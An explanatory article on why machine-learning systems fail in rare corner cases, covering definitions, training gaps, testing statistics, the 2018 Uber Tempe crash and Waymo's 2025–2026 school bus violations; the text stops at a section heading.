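# Why AI systems fail in unusual situations, and how corner cases are tested and documented in safety-critical work with people

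## What corner cases are and why training on typical data misses them

In machine learning, engineers adjust a program until its outputs fit a large collection of examples, instead of writing the rules by hand. The method works well in new situations that resemble the examples. It works less well in corner cases, where two or more conditions are rare or extreme at the same time, such as an icy road with a low sun in the driver's eyes. Many engineers use the term more loosely, for any rare and difficult situation. Corner cases matter most where a mistake can injure someone, as in driving cars, reading medical scans and controlling aircraft with software, and where a person is responsible for stepping in when the software goes wrong.

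### The vocabulary

An edge case needs only one unusual condition. For a kitchen scale, weighing a pinch of saffron is an edge case because the weight is at the bottom of the scale's range. Weighing it in a freezing garage is a corner case because the temperature is unusual too. "Rare case" can refer to either when the difference does not matter.

The long tail (or heavy tail) is the set of events that are each improbable but together common enough to matter. A family doctor may never see a particular rare disease in their career, yet will regularly see patients who have some rare disease. The name comes from a graph that ranks events by frequency, with a high hump at the left and a long, thin strip extending to the right.

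Researchers choose how rare an event must be to belong to that strip. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs at Waymo, the American robotaxi company, for construction zones, debris, special vehicles and other difficult scenes. Their software flagged 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept 30% of that, which left 0.03%. The dataset includes a flock of birds and a falling scooter. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) describes a driving dataset with a far looser threshold. Its long tail includes accidents, road closures, bad weather and anything outside the most frequent 80% in an older reference collection. Since 88% of scenes take place by day, all night driving qualifies. Readers therefore need to know the cut-off to interpret a claim that a vehicle copes with the long tail.

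Engineers call an input out-of-distribution when it differs from the data used to train the system. For example, a snowy mountain pass is out-of-distribution for someone who learned to drive on flat roads in summer. An input can also be rare but still in-distribution. Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, uses an American lottery as an example in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. A record of a million Powerball tickets will almost certainly contain no grand prize, because the odds are 1 in 292,201,338. The grand prize still belongs to the distribution that the record samples, and for most players it is the most important outcome. Koopman describes a severe crash as the harmful equivalent of the grand prize, because it is very rare per mile and absent from most data but matters most.

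The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. It is similar to a ladder label that gives a maximum load and prohibits use in high wind. A driverless taxi's ODD might specify the city, speed range and weather in which the car may carry passengers.

Common sense is everyday knowledge of how things and people behave that lets a person act sensibly in a new situation. Koopman recalls seeing a person at the side of a road and a dog in the middle of it. He slowed down because something looked odd, then noticed that the dog was standing only on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash he could not see. If he had driven between them, he would have dragged the dog down the road. Each thing in the scene was ordinary. Some researchers argue that AI lacks this kind of top-down reasoning, which applies general knowledge to a particular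 case.

Human-AI teaming (HAT) is an arrangement in which a person and an AI system share a task and the person can question, correct or override the system. For example, a driver overrides her navigation app when she ignores a short cut because she remembers that the lane floods in autumn. The term is used particularly in aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA issues concept paper addresses AI challenges in aviation* reports that the European regulator introduced it with guidance for systems that do more than assist. Driverless taxi companies rely on a looser arrangement, remote assistance, in which a remote worker helps a vehicle that has sent a request. Koopman sets four conditions for such help to work, the first being that the vehicle can detect when it needs help. People who work with AI systems are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough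 checking.

### Definitions that disagree

Aviation definitions of corner cases are based on the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is designed to operate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls a situation an edge case when one ODD parameter has a rare value, and a corner case when at least two do. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) uses extreme values instead of rare ones. It places an edge case on the boundary of the ODD, where exactly one parameter is at its minimum or maximum, and a corner case that the system must handle at a vertex, where boundaries meet.

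Their example is a model for the take-off phase, with speeds from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from sea level to 15,000 feet. For this model, an aircraft at Mach 0.1 and sea level is an edge case, and one at Mach 0.4 and sea level is a corner case. These labels depend on which limits are used, because the larger component around the model has to work down to 1,300 feet below sea level, and Mach 0.1 at sea level is ordinary for that component.

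Engineers can list these edges and corners from the ODD alone, before they collect any data, but the list will miss whatever the ODD leaves out. EASA and Kaakai and colleagues both use the word "novelty" for data that fall inside the ODD as written but would fall outside it if a missing parameter were added. The ODD's limits can also be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so a team that set that speed as the limit with lighter aircraft in mind would discover the missing requirement only in operation.

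Koopman defines edge cases for driverless vehicles by the training data rather than by operating parameters. An edge case is anything missing from that data or under-represented in it, whether or not people find it rare. High-visibility vests are common, but they are an edge case for a car whose developers kept it away from construction zones. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or roadworks.

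Koopman goes further and says that, equipment defects aside, a vehicle that makes a mistake has by definition met an edge case. This is hard to accept, because a definition that treats the mistake itself as proof can never turn out wrong and doesn't help anyone find edge cases beforehand. It also has no obvious place for a model that had plenty of relevant examples but learned the wrong lesson from them. Koopman anticipates the objection and replies that it is really about whether anyone can improve the training. But a safety team has good reason to distinguish missing examples from wrong lessons, since more data is a remedy for the first and perhaps not for the second.

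*Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) defines a corner case as a combination of normal operating parameters, such as an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. Such a combination is an edge case only if it is rare and has a new effect that requires special design work. An edge case, such as a light haze in which the vehicle's perception fails, may look unremarkable to a person.

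Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, try to replace lists of examples with a formula. Write x for what the sensor records, y for the correct label and P for the distribution of the pairs in the training data. A new observation is then a corner case if and only if

P(x, y) ≈ 0.

Schmidt and colleagues divide corner cases by what has changed. In a semantic corner case, an unfamiliar object appears in a familiar scene, such as an aeroplane for a model trained only on images of ordinary streets. In a co-variate corner case, the objects are familiar but the whole image has shifted, as in fog. Once engineers add foggy images to the training set, fog is no longer a corner case. A list of hard scenes can also mislead by including conditions that are normal for some systems. An existing taxonomy counts a traffic jam as an anomaly,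 but the BMW and Daimler systems that take over the driving from a person work only in traffic jams.

Taken literally, the formula gives almost every new image a probability of zero, because hardly any two photographs are identical. Schmidt and colleagues instead estimate how densely the training data cluster around a new image, measured in the network's internal features, and then choose a threshold. The result depends on how well those features capture the differences that matter. If they do not distinguish a pole standing in the ground from one in someone's hand, the method will treat two scenes that call for opposite behaviour as similar. It also misses dangers that no single image contains, such as a child who might run out from behind a parked car.

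The same damp road can be an edge case under one definition and not under another. Someone who reads that a company has tested its edge cases therefore needs to know whether the company went through a list of operating limits, looked for gaps in its data or measured distances in a network.

### How training produces the gaps

Training begins with a cost function, a formula that turns the difference between the model's output and the correct answer into a number. The training software computes this number for the examples, takes the average, and changes the model's parameters slightly in whatever direction lowers it. Then it repeats the step, a great many times. If a share q of the examples is rare, the quantity that training drives down is

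average error = (1 − q) × error on common examples + q × error on rare examples.

If rare cases make up 0.03% of a dataset, the same share that remained of Waymo's logs, a million examples contain 300 of them. A model that fails on all 300 and on nothing else is right 99.97% of the time. Correcting those 300 raises the average exactly as much as correcting 300 ordinary examples, and it is usually harder, because ordinary examples resemble one another and a single adjustment can correct many at once. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) write in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that a model can get a high average score by being approximately correct only in the region that holds most of the probability. Randomly splitting the data into training and test sets hides the problem, because rare cases then make up the same 0.03% of the test set.

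Engineers can make a network learn more from rare examples by weighting errors on them more heavily or repeating them more often during training, and a large enough network can fit even the unusual ones. But neither method helps with a situation that has no examples, and a network that fits the only training photograph of an overturned lorry may still fail on another overturned lorry.

Koopman illustrates how a model handles inputs unlike its training examples by imagining a graph with two clusters of data, one from dry days and one from wet days. A damp road after the rain has stopped falls between them. The model has to produce some output, and without examples from the gap it may treat the damp road as fully dry or fully wet, more or less arbitrarily. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both clusters, where the model has no basis for extending the pattern. Koopman offers this picture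 only as intuition. Real driving data have far more than two dimensions, which makes "between" a much vaguer idea. The distinction still matters in practice, because more data from damp days may fill the gap, while floods require a kind of example that the developers never collected.

Both of those roads involve a condition missing from the data. Koopman's other example involves only people, poles and stop signs, which any decent training set contains many of. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the fixed pole of a stop sign, a driver should stop, let the person cross, and go. If a construction worker is holding a pole with a stop sign on it, the driver should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". The right action depends on how the objects go together, so a system can detect every object correctly and still make the wrong decision. The clues are small: whether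 the base of the pole touches the road, whether the person is wearing high-visibility clothing, and whether there are roadworks, which may be out of sight round a bend.

Training data can also contain many examples of each condition but few or none of a particular combination. Suppose that ice, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway each occur in one mile out of 100, independently of one another. A million miles of data would then contain about 10,000 miles of each, but all four would occur together in only one mile out of 100 million, on average. Real conditions are not independent. Ice and a low sun are both common on winter mornings, for example, so the combination may be much more common than this, and multiplying the separate rates does not give its true rate.

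A model sometimes performs well on typical data for a reason that has little to do with the task. Geirhos and colleagues call this shortcut learning, and illustrate it with a toy network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify by location. At least three rules fitted the training data: shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and nothing in the data favoured shape, the rule that people had in mind.

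Networks also learn shortcuts outside the laboratory. Those that recognise cows on grass can fail on a cow at the beach, because grass was a good predictor of cows in the training photographs. A system for detecting pneumonia on X-rays did well at a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there. Geirhos and colleagues add that larger datasets do not remove such shortcuts, because a bias in how people collect pictures remains when they collect more. When a system relies on a shortcut, even a familiar object becomes a rare case if what usually appears with it is missing.

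These failures would be easier to tolerate if the model showed some sign of doubt, because a person could then take over. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) states that a driverless vehicle needs a way to detect that it has met a surprise. Models often give no such sign. A standard image classifier divides a total score of 1 among the labels on its list, so an unfamiliar object's score goes to familiar labels unless the designers have added one for "none of these". *VL-Calibration* (2026) reports a manual review of 1,000 samples from vision-language models, which take in images and text together and answer in words. Most of the confident wrong answers rested on visual details that the models had misread or that were absent from the picture. In some of the others, expectations from training overrode what the image showed.

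Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, measured the effect with photographs of food. Two small models had to pick the correct dish name from four options, with the picture either clean or degraded by blur, glare, compression, tilt, loss of resolution or darkness. Only severe darkness greatly reduced accuracy. One model, Qwen2-VL-2B, fell from 99% correct to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but its average stated confidence was still 87%. Across all the conditions, its average confidence stayed between 87% and 90%.

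Ferdous also tested a second signal, the probability the model assigned to the words of its own answer. In most conditions, given one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher probability at least 90% of the time. In severe darkness the figure dropped to 62%, with a margin of error that included chance (50%). Because the signal was unreliable where it was most needed, Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the picture reaches the model. Ferdous, an independent researcher working alone, ran a small experiment with about 100 images per condition, artificial darkening and a format that did not let the models decline to answer. The experiment leaves open whether much larger models have the same problem.

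### Why fixing cases one by one can fail

Developers can test-drive a vehicle and fix the failures they find, but how much this helps depends on how many kinds of hazard there are and how often each one occurs. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two hypothetical cases in which a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each met once in 100 million miles, so a billion miles of testing would reveal each kind about ten times. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each met once in 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing would then reveal only about 1% of them, and fixing all of those would increase the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

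Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of hazard, each met once in 10 million miles on average, so that a hazard of some kind occurs every 1,000 miles on average. If hazards arrive at random, the chance that a given kind has still not appeared after n miles is e^(−n/10,000,000). After 1 million miles that chance is e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%, so engineers have met about 9.5% of the kinds. If they fix each kind they meet, the rate improves only to one hazard in about 1,105 miles. After 10 million miles they have met 63% of the kinds, and the rate is one in about 2,718 miles. After 100 million miles, less than one kind remains on average, and the rate is one in about 22 million miles.

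That favorable result assumes that all hazards are equally frequent. If their frequencies differ, let λ be the number of times per mile that a given kind of hazard occurs. The hazard rate that remains after n miles of testing and fixing is the sum of λ × e^(−λn) over all kinds. As n grows, the terms for frequent kinds shrink quickly, while those for very rare kinds barely change.

In a second hypothetical world, there is again one hazard per 1,000 miles. Half of the encounters involve 100 common kinds of hazard, each met once in 200,000 miles. The other half involve a million rare kinds, each met once in 2 billion miles.

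| Miles of testing, with every discovered hazard fixed | Miles per hazard, 10,000 equally frequent kinds | Miles per hazard, 100 frequent and 1 million rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1,105 | 1,988 |
| 10 million | 2,718 | 2,010 |
| 100 million | about 22 million | 2,103 |

With unequal frequencies, the first million miles nearly double the distance between hazards, but the next 99 million add only about 6%, so extrapolating from the early progress would greatly overestimate later gains. Both columns are optimistic because they assume that every fix works the first time and introduces no new fault. Nobody knows the true mix of frequencies on real roads, and Koopman still put a question mark on the phrase "heavy tail distribution" when he used it in 2018.

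If a system completes n trials without a failure, the upper 95% bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If p is the chance of failure in one trial, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. For small p, the solution is very nearly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. A program that has read 300 scans without an error may therefore still be wrong on one scan in 100. Similarly, a million miles driven without meeting a certain hazard are compatible with meeting it once every 333,000 miles.

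Measuring the risk of rare disasters takes a very large amount of testing. Koopman, Kane and Black start from the American road death rate of 2016, one death per 85 million miles. To be 95% sure that a driverless car does no worse, its makers would need 255 million test miles without a death, three times the average distance per death. If one death occurs during testing, the requirement rises to 403 million miles, and if two occur, it rises to 535 million. Changing the software may add to the requirement, because the earlier miles were driven by a different system. When a team fixes hazards during testing, less of its mileage is therefore evidence about the car it intends to sell.

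The rule also requires trials that are independent and resemble the conditions of use. A bound of this kind can be one piece of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. But a million sunny miles in Arizona provide almost no evidence about driving in snow, so teams also look at coverage, the share of a defined set of conditions that their data or tests have exercised. Independence is a less obvious problem. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that every vehicle in a fleet has the same software defects, and that many rare events affect all of its vehicles at once, such as a blizzard, a clock change, or Halloween night, when pedestrians across a city wear costumes.

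## The Tempe crash of 2018: a pedestrian the software did not expect

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian recorded as killed by a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's sensor records and video of the woman in the driver's seat. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds in detail and describes the company decisions that led up to them.

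The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added an experimental driving system with eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Uber had defined the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it was allowed to drive, as roads Uber had mapped, at up to 45 mph, by day or night, and in any weather except heavy rain and snow. The situation on North Mill Avenue that evening fell within this domain. The road was dry, the street lamps were on, and the car was doing about 44 mph on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop.

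### How the software lost track of her

The software classified every object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", and usually assigned it a goal based on that class. For example, the goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. The software combined this goal with the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history, to predict where the object would go next.

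Two rules made this method fragile. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using that object's history. The software also assigned no goal to objects in the class "other", so it assumed that they would stay where they were and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
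| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later classes) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

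When the radar first detected Herzberg, she was about 350 feet ahead and walking from the median towards the right-hand side of the road. She kept crossing, but each time the software gave her a new label, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. At 4.2 seconds before impact, for instance, it classified her as a vehicle with no history and predicted that she would stay still. At 3.9 seconds it had a short history again, but it assumed that a vehicle would follow the lane, so it predicted that she would move along the lane instead of across it.

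The lost history explains only part of the wrong prediction. The label "bicycle" did not change from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so the software had about a second to build a new history. It still predicted movement along the left lane. This suggests that the software gave more weight to the assumed goal than to the sideways movement that the sensors were recording.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane. The software again classified her as a stationary "other" and planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. Three tenths of a second later, the plan was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency.

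### The delay before braking

Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³, to prevent a collision. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second. This gave it time to check the hazard and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over, although no sound or light signalled that the delay had begun. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres.

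After that second, the car braked if it could still avoid a collision within its braking limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car moving at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

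Uber's limits on braking were also part of the problem. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. If it had braked at once within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because the braking had to build up so slowly. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. These estimates ignore any lag in the brakes.

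The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched them off whenever its system was driving because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The factory system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software had detected the emergency in the actual crash. It avoided her in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

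Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfectly working sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, physically tested the same model of car with a crash dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

### A person with a bicycle, away from a crossing

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software assigned pedestrians an explicit goal only when they were near a marked crossing. It could still use a person's observed speed and direction to predict that they would cross elsewhere, but only while it continuously classified them as a pedestrian. It never did so with Herzberg, who was 380 feet from the nearest crossing.

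In both reports, the NTSB attributes the failed classification to this gap in the design and to her crossing where there was no marked crossing, but it does not explain how her location could change her label. The bicycle may also have contributed, because the software had separate classes for pedestrians and cyclists, and she was on foot with a bicycle. The label "bicycle" was partly right, but the harm came from the prediction attached to it, which suited a rider travelling along the lane. As in Koopman's example of a worker holding a stop sign, the problem was a combination of familiar things.

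Pedestrians crossing away from marked crossings were also a familiar hazard. Uber's operator training simulated them with motorised dummies on a closed course. Operators told investigators they met such pedestrians "routinely", according to one part of the report, or "occasionally", according to another. A brick path on the median looked like a walkway, although signs beside it prohibited crossing. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, noted in a separate statement that over 70% of pedestrian deaths in the US occur between intersections and nearly 75% in darkness. He called the crash predictable and avoidable.

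Uber's fleet had driven this loop about 50,000 times before the crash, but that record was weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. By the rule of three, 50,000 laps without hitting a pedestrian are compatible with hitting one about every 17,000 laps, even if the software had stayed the same throughout.

Uber's crash records listed 37 crashes and incidents since September 2016 in which its test vehicles were driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the test car. But in one, a test car had hit a bent bollard that leaned out of a bicycle lane. That crash was a small warning, because the bollard, like the pedestrian in Tempe, was a familiar thing in an unfamiliar position.

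### The person in the driver's seat

Uber required its operators to watch the road and the system, to hold their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, and to take over in an emergency. They also had to record unusual events on a tablet. The operator in the Tempe car was streaming a television show on her phone, placed low in the centre console. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. In about the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and the final glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but the tablet's records show that she had not touched it since the start of the lap.

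An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. Herzberg appears in the car's video only about 2 seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see much further than the video suggested. A police officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, though this was easier than spotting Herzberg would have been, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and looking for a pedestrian. The NTSB made a more cautious estimate from the shape of the road. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and an alert driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking.

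Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events. It then gave both jobs to one person, because the tablet had made logging easier and the change let Uber run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people. Uber's operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had nobody beside her to notice if she was looking at something else.

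Cameras inside the cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators who had broken the phone rules. The real number of violations was probably higher, since they checked so rarely. Uber dismissed nine of the 18 and retrained the other nine. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* shows that the company's disciplinary scheme called for dismissing anyone who physically used a phone while operating a test car. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

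### What the NTSB found at fault

The NTSB attributed the operator's inattention to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it seldom fails. This differs from automation bias, which researchers have measured in doctors who accept a wrong suggestion, because a complacent person may not be looking at all. Complacency was particularly dangerous in Uber's design because the software withheld emergency braking and relied on the operator to watch the road, while each uneventful lap gave her less reason to do so.

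The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight and failure to guard against driver complacency, along with Arizona's weak supervision of testing and the fact that Herzberg, the pedestrian, crossed under the influence of drugs. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that state bodies had collected no safety information from the companies.

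In *Death By Uber 4*, a critique of the investigation, Green objects to the NTSB naming the operator as the probable cause and Uber only as a contributor. He agrees with the NTSB that dozens of routine laps made a loss of vigilance inevitable, so he finds this ranking inexplicable. He regards "automation complacency" as folk psychology that attributes the fault to a person's mental state.

His objection to the ranking is a good one. The NTSB itself writes that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and a company that relies on them to do it takes a foreseeable risk. But an inevitable loss of vigilance doesn't fully explain why she was watching a show on her phone. The show was already streaming at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached public roads, so her attention didn't just drift during the trip. Earlier laps may have convinced her that watching was safe, but she still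 chose to do it, and regular checks of the video might have revealed that.

The NTSB also distinguished between groups of failures that the phrase "the car did not recognise her" would lump together. Uber had responded to each group by the time it resumed testing in December 2018, although some of the organisational work was only beginning.

| Area | Fault | Uber's response |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and prediction | The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path | It keeps an object's earlier positions when the class changes, and can predict a crossing anywhere |
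| Braking design | The software did not brake hard to soften an unavoidable crash, and Uber had disabled Volvo's system without fully replacing it | Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce an impact, and kept Volvo's system on |
| Supervision | One operator did two jobs, and managers rarely checked the video | Two people ride in each car, and a camera sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds |
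| Company safety practice | Uber's test group had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager, and enforced its drug-testing policy only sporadically | It set up a separate safety department and began a safety management system that it expected to take four to five years |

### Common sense or a missing requirement

The crash can look like a lack of common sense. A driver who sees something moving steadily across the road will slow down before knowing what it is, and will still treat it as the same object when it starts to look more like a bicycle than a car. Uber's software had no general way of doing either.

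A missing requirement helps explain the crash. Uber knew that people cross roads outside marked crossings and trained its operators to expect this, but it did not require its software to do the same. Its engineers later fixed the software's predictions with two specific changes, without giving it a general understanding of people. Volvo's braking system also lacked that understanding, yet it would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

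"Missing requirement" can be an empty explanation, because after any accident someone can write the rule that would have prevented it. In this case, Uber's own training programme covered the hazard before the crash, so the company could have written the rule in time. The NTSB attributes even the failure to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian to the missing requirement, but doesn't explain the link. A missing requirement also doesn't explain the braking delay, which Uber chose deliberately, counting on a human to compensate. That person presumably had ordinary common sense but could not use it while looking at her phone. Common sense would matter more for a hazard that nobody had identified beforehand.

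Uber also simulated the crash with its September 2018 software. It reported that this version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Because Uber was testing its own software on a case it already knew, the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual combinations of circumstances. When Uber returned to public roads that December, it limited its cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a top speed of 25 mph.

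## Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025–2026: a failure that persisted after a fix

Uber had never required its software in Tempe to expect people crossing away from a marked crossing, but Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to yield to stopped school buses. Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a hinged stop sign on the left side of the bus) out. In 2025, school districts in two cities nevertheless recorded the taxis driving past such buses. Waymo updated the software in its whole fleet that November, but the violations continued.

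### The first reports and the recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta came out of a side street, facing the right side of a school bus that was letting children off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the taxi stopping, then steering around the front of the bus and along its entire left side, passing near the children and then past the extended stop arm. NHTSA reasoned that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had very likely done something similar before.

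Atlanta's public schools counted six violations by Waymo cars between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). In Austin, the school district checked its bus-camera footage only after hearing about Atlanta. Its bus drivers had reported nothing, an assistant police chief says in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Cities without such cameras may therefore have had violations that nobody noticed.

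By 20 November the Austin district had found 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo from the district's lawyers, describes a taxi that passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the taxi was still in the road. The lawyers add that five violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that its software updates were in place. They concluded that the updates were not working, but it was too early to tell. Waymo did not finish installing the new software until 17 November, so some of the five taxis may have been running the old version.

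The district demanded that Waymo keep its taxis off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed the update was sufficient. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles with NHTSA. The recall did not require returning any cars, since Waymo owned them all and had already installed the remedy. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025) that the updates had brought performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers".

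### The violations after the update

On 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished the update, one of its taxis in Austin passed a stopped school bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, so a sudden change in the signal can hardly explain the failure. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas* quotes a critic of the company who took the incident as proof that the new software had not solved the problem.

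Around dawn on 19 December, another Waymo taxi slowed but did not stop completely as an adult and a child crossed in front of it outside an apartment building, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. By then Austin's cameras had recorded at least 22 violations, and children were visible in seven of the videos. More violations followed on 12 and 14 January 2026. The NTSB, which had investigated the Tempe crash, opened an investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports that the agency later added an incident from 25 March, in which a taxi passed a bus while children were boarding.

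In November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and replaced it with a recall query, which examines whether a manufacturer's remedy worked. The query, RQ26006, began on 6 November and covers 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes NHTSA's statement in the filing that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Opening a query does not establish that the remedy failed, and NHTSA still has to determine what caused the later incidents. In Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

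The NTSB may take longer to reach a conclusion. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the agency's final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began, or between January 2027 and January 2028.

### Why a simple rule is hard to follow

Drivers may treat a moving school bus as a large, slow vehicle, and may go around one parked without its signals on. When the red lights flash and the stop arm comes out, they must stop and wait until the bus driver switches the signals off, which may be after all the children in view have gone. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (NHTSA, 2025) defines the behaviour under investigation to cover buses that are preparing to load or unload, doing so, or finishing. A taxi therefore has to recognise a school bus and follow the stages of its stop over time.

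Whether oncoming drivers must stop for a school bus also depends on the road layout. In Texas, they may continue if a physical barrier or a strip of land separates the two directions, but not if only painted lines do. In the first Atlanta incident, the taxi faced the right side of the bus and probably had a poor view of the clearest signal, the stop arm on the left. It could still have detected the lights, the children and the crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front of the bus.

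The rule for a stopped school bus can also be confused with the rule for an ordinary stop sign, where a driver stops, checks that the way is clear, and goes. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin district, says in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that Waymo's taxis treated the buses like stop signs, and that some did not stop at all. Koopman's example of a road worker with a hand-held stop sign can cause the same confusion.

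None of these conditions is rare in itself. Austin's 519 buses stop for children every school morning and afternoon. Stopped buses are a small part of a taxi's mileage, but that share is a poor measure of how often a mistake could put a child in danger.

### What Waymo found in its software

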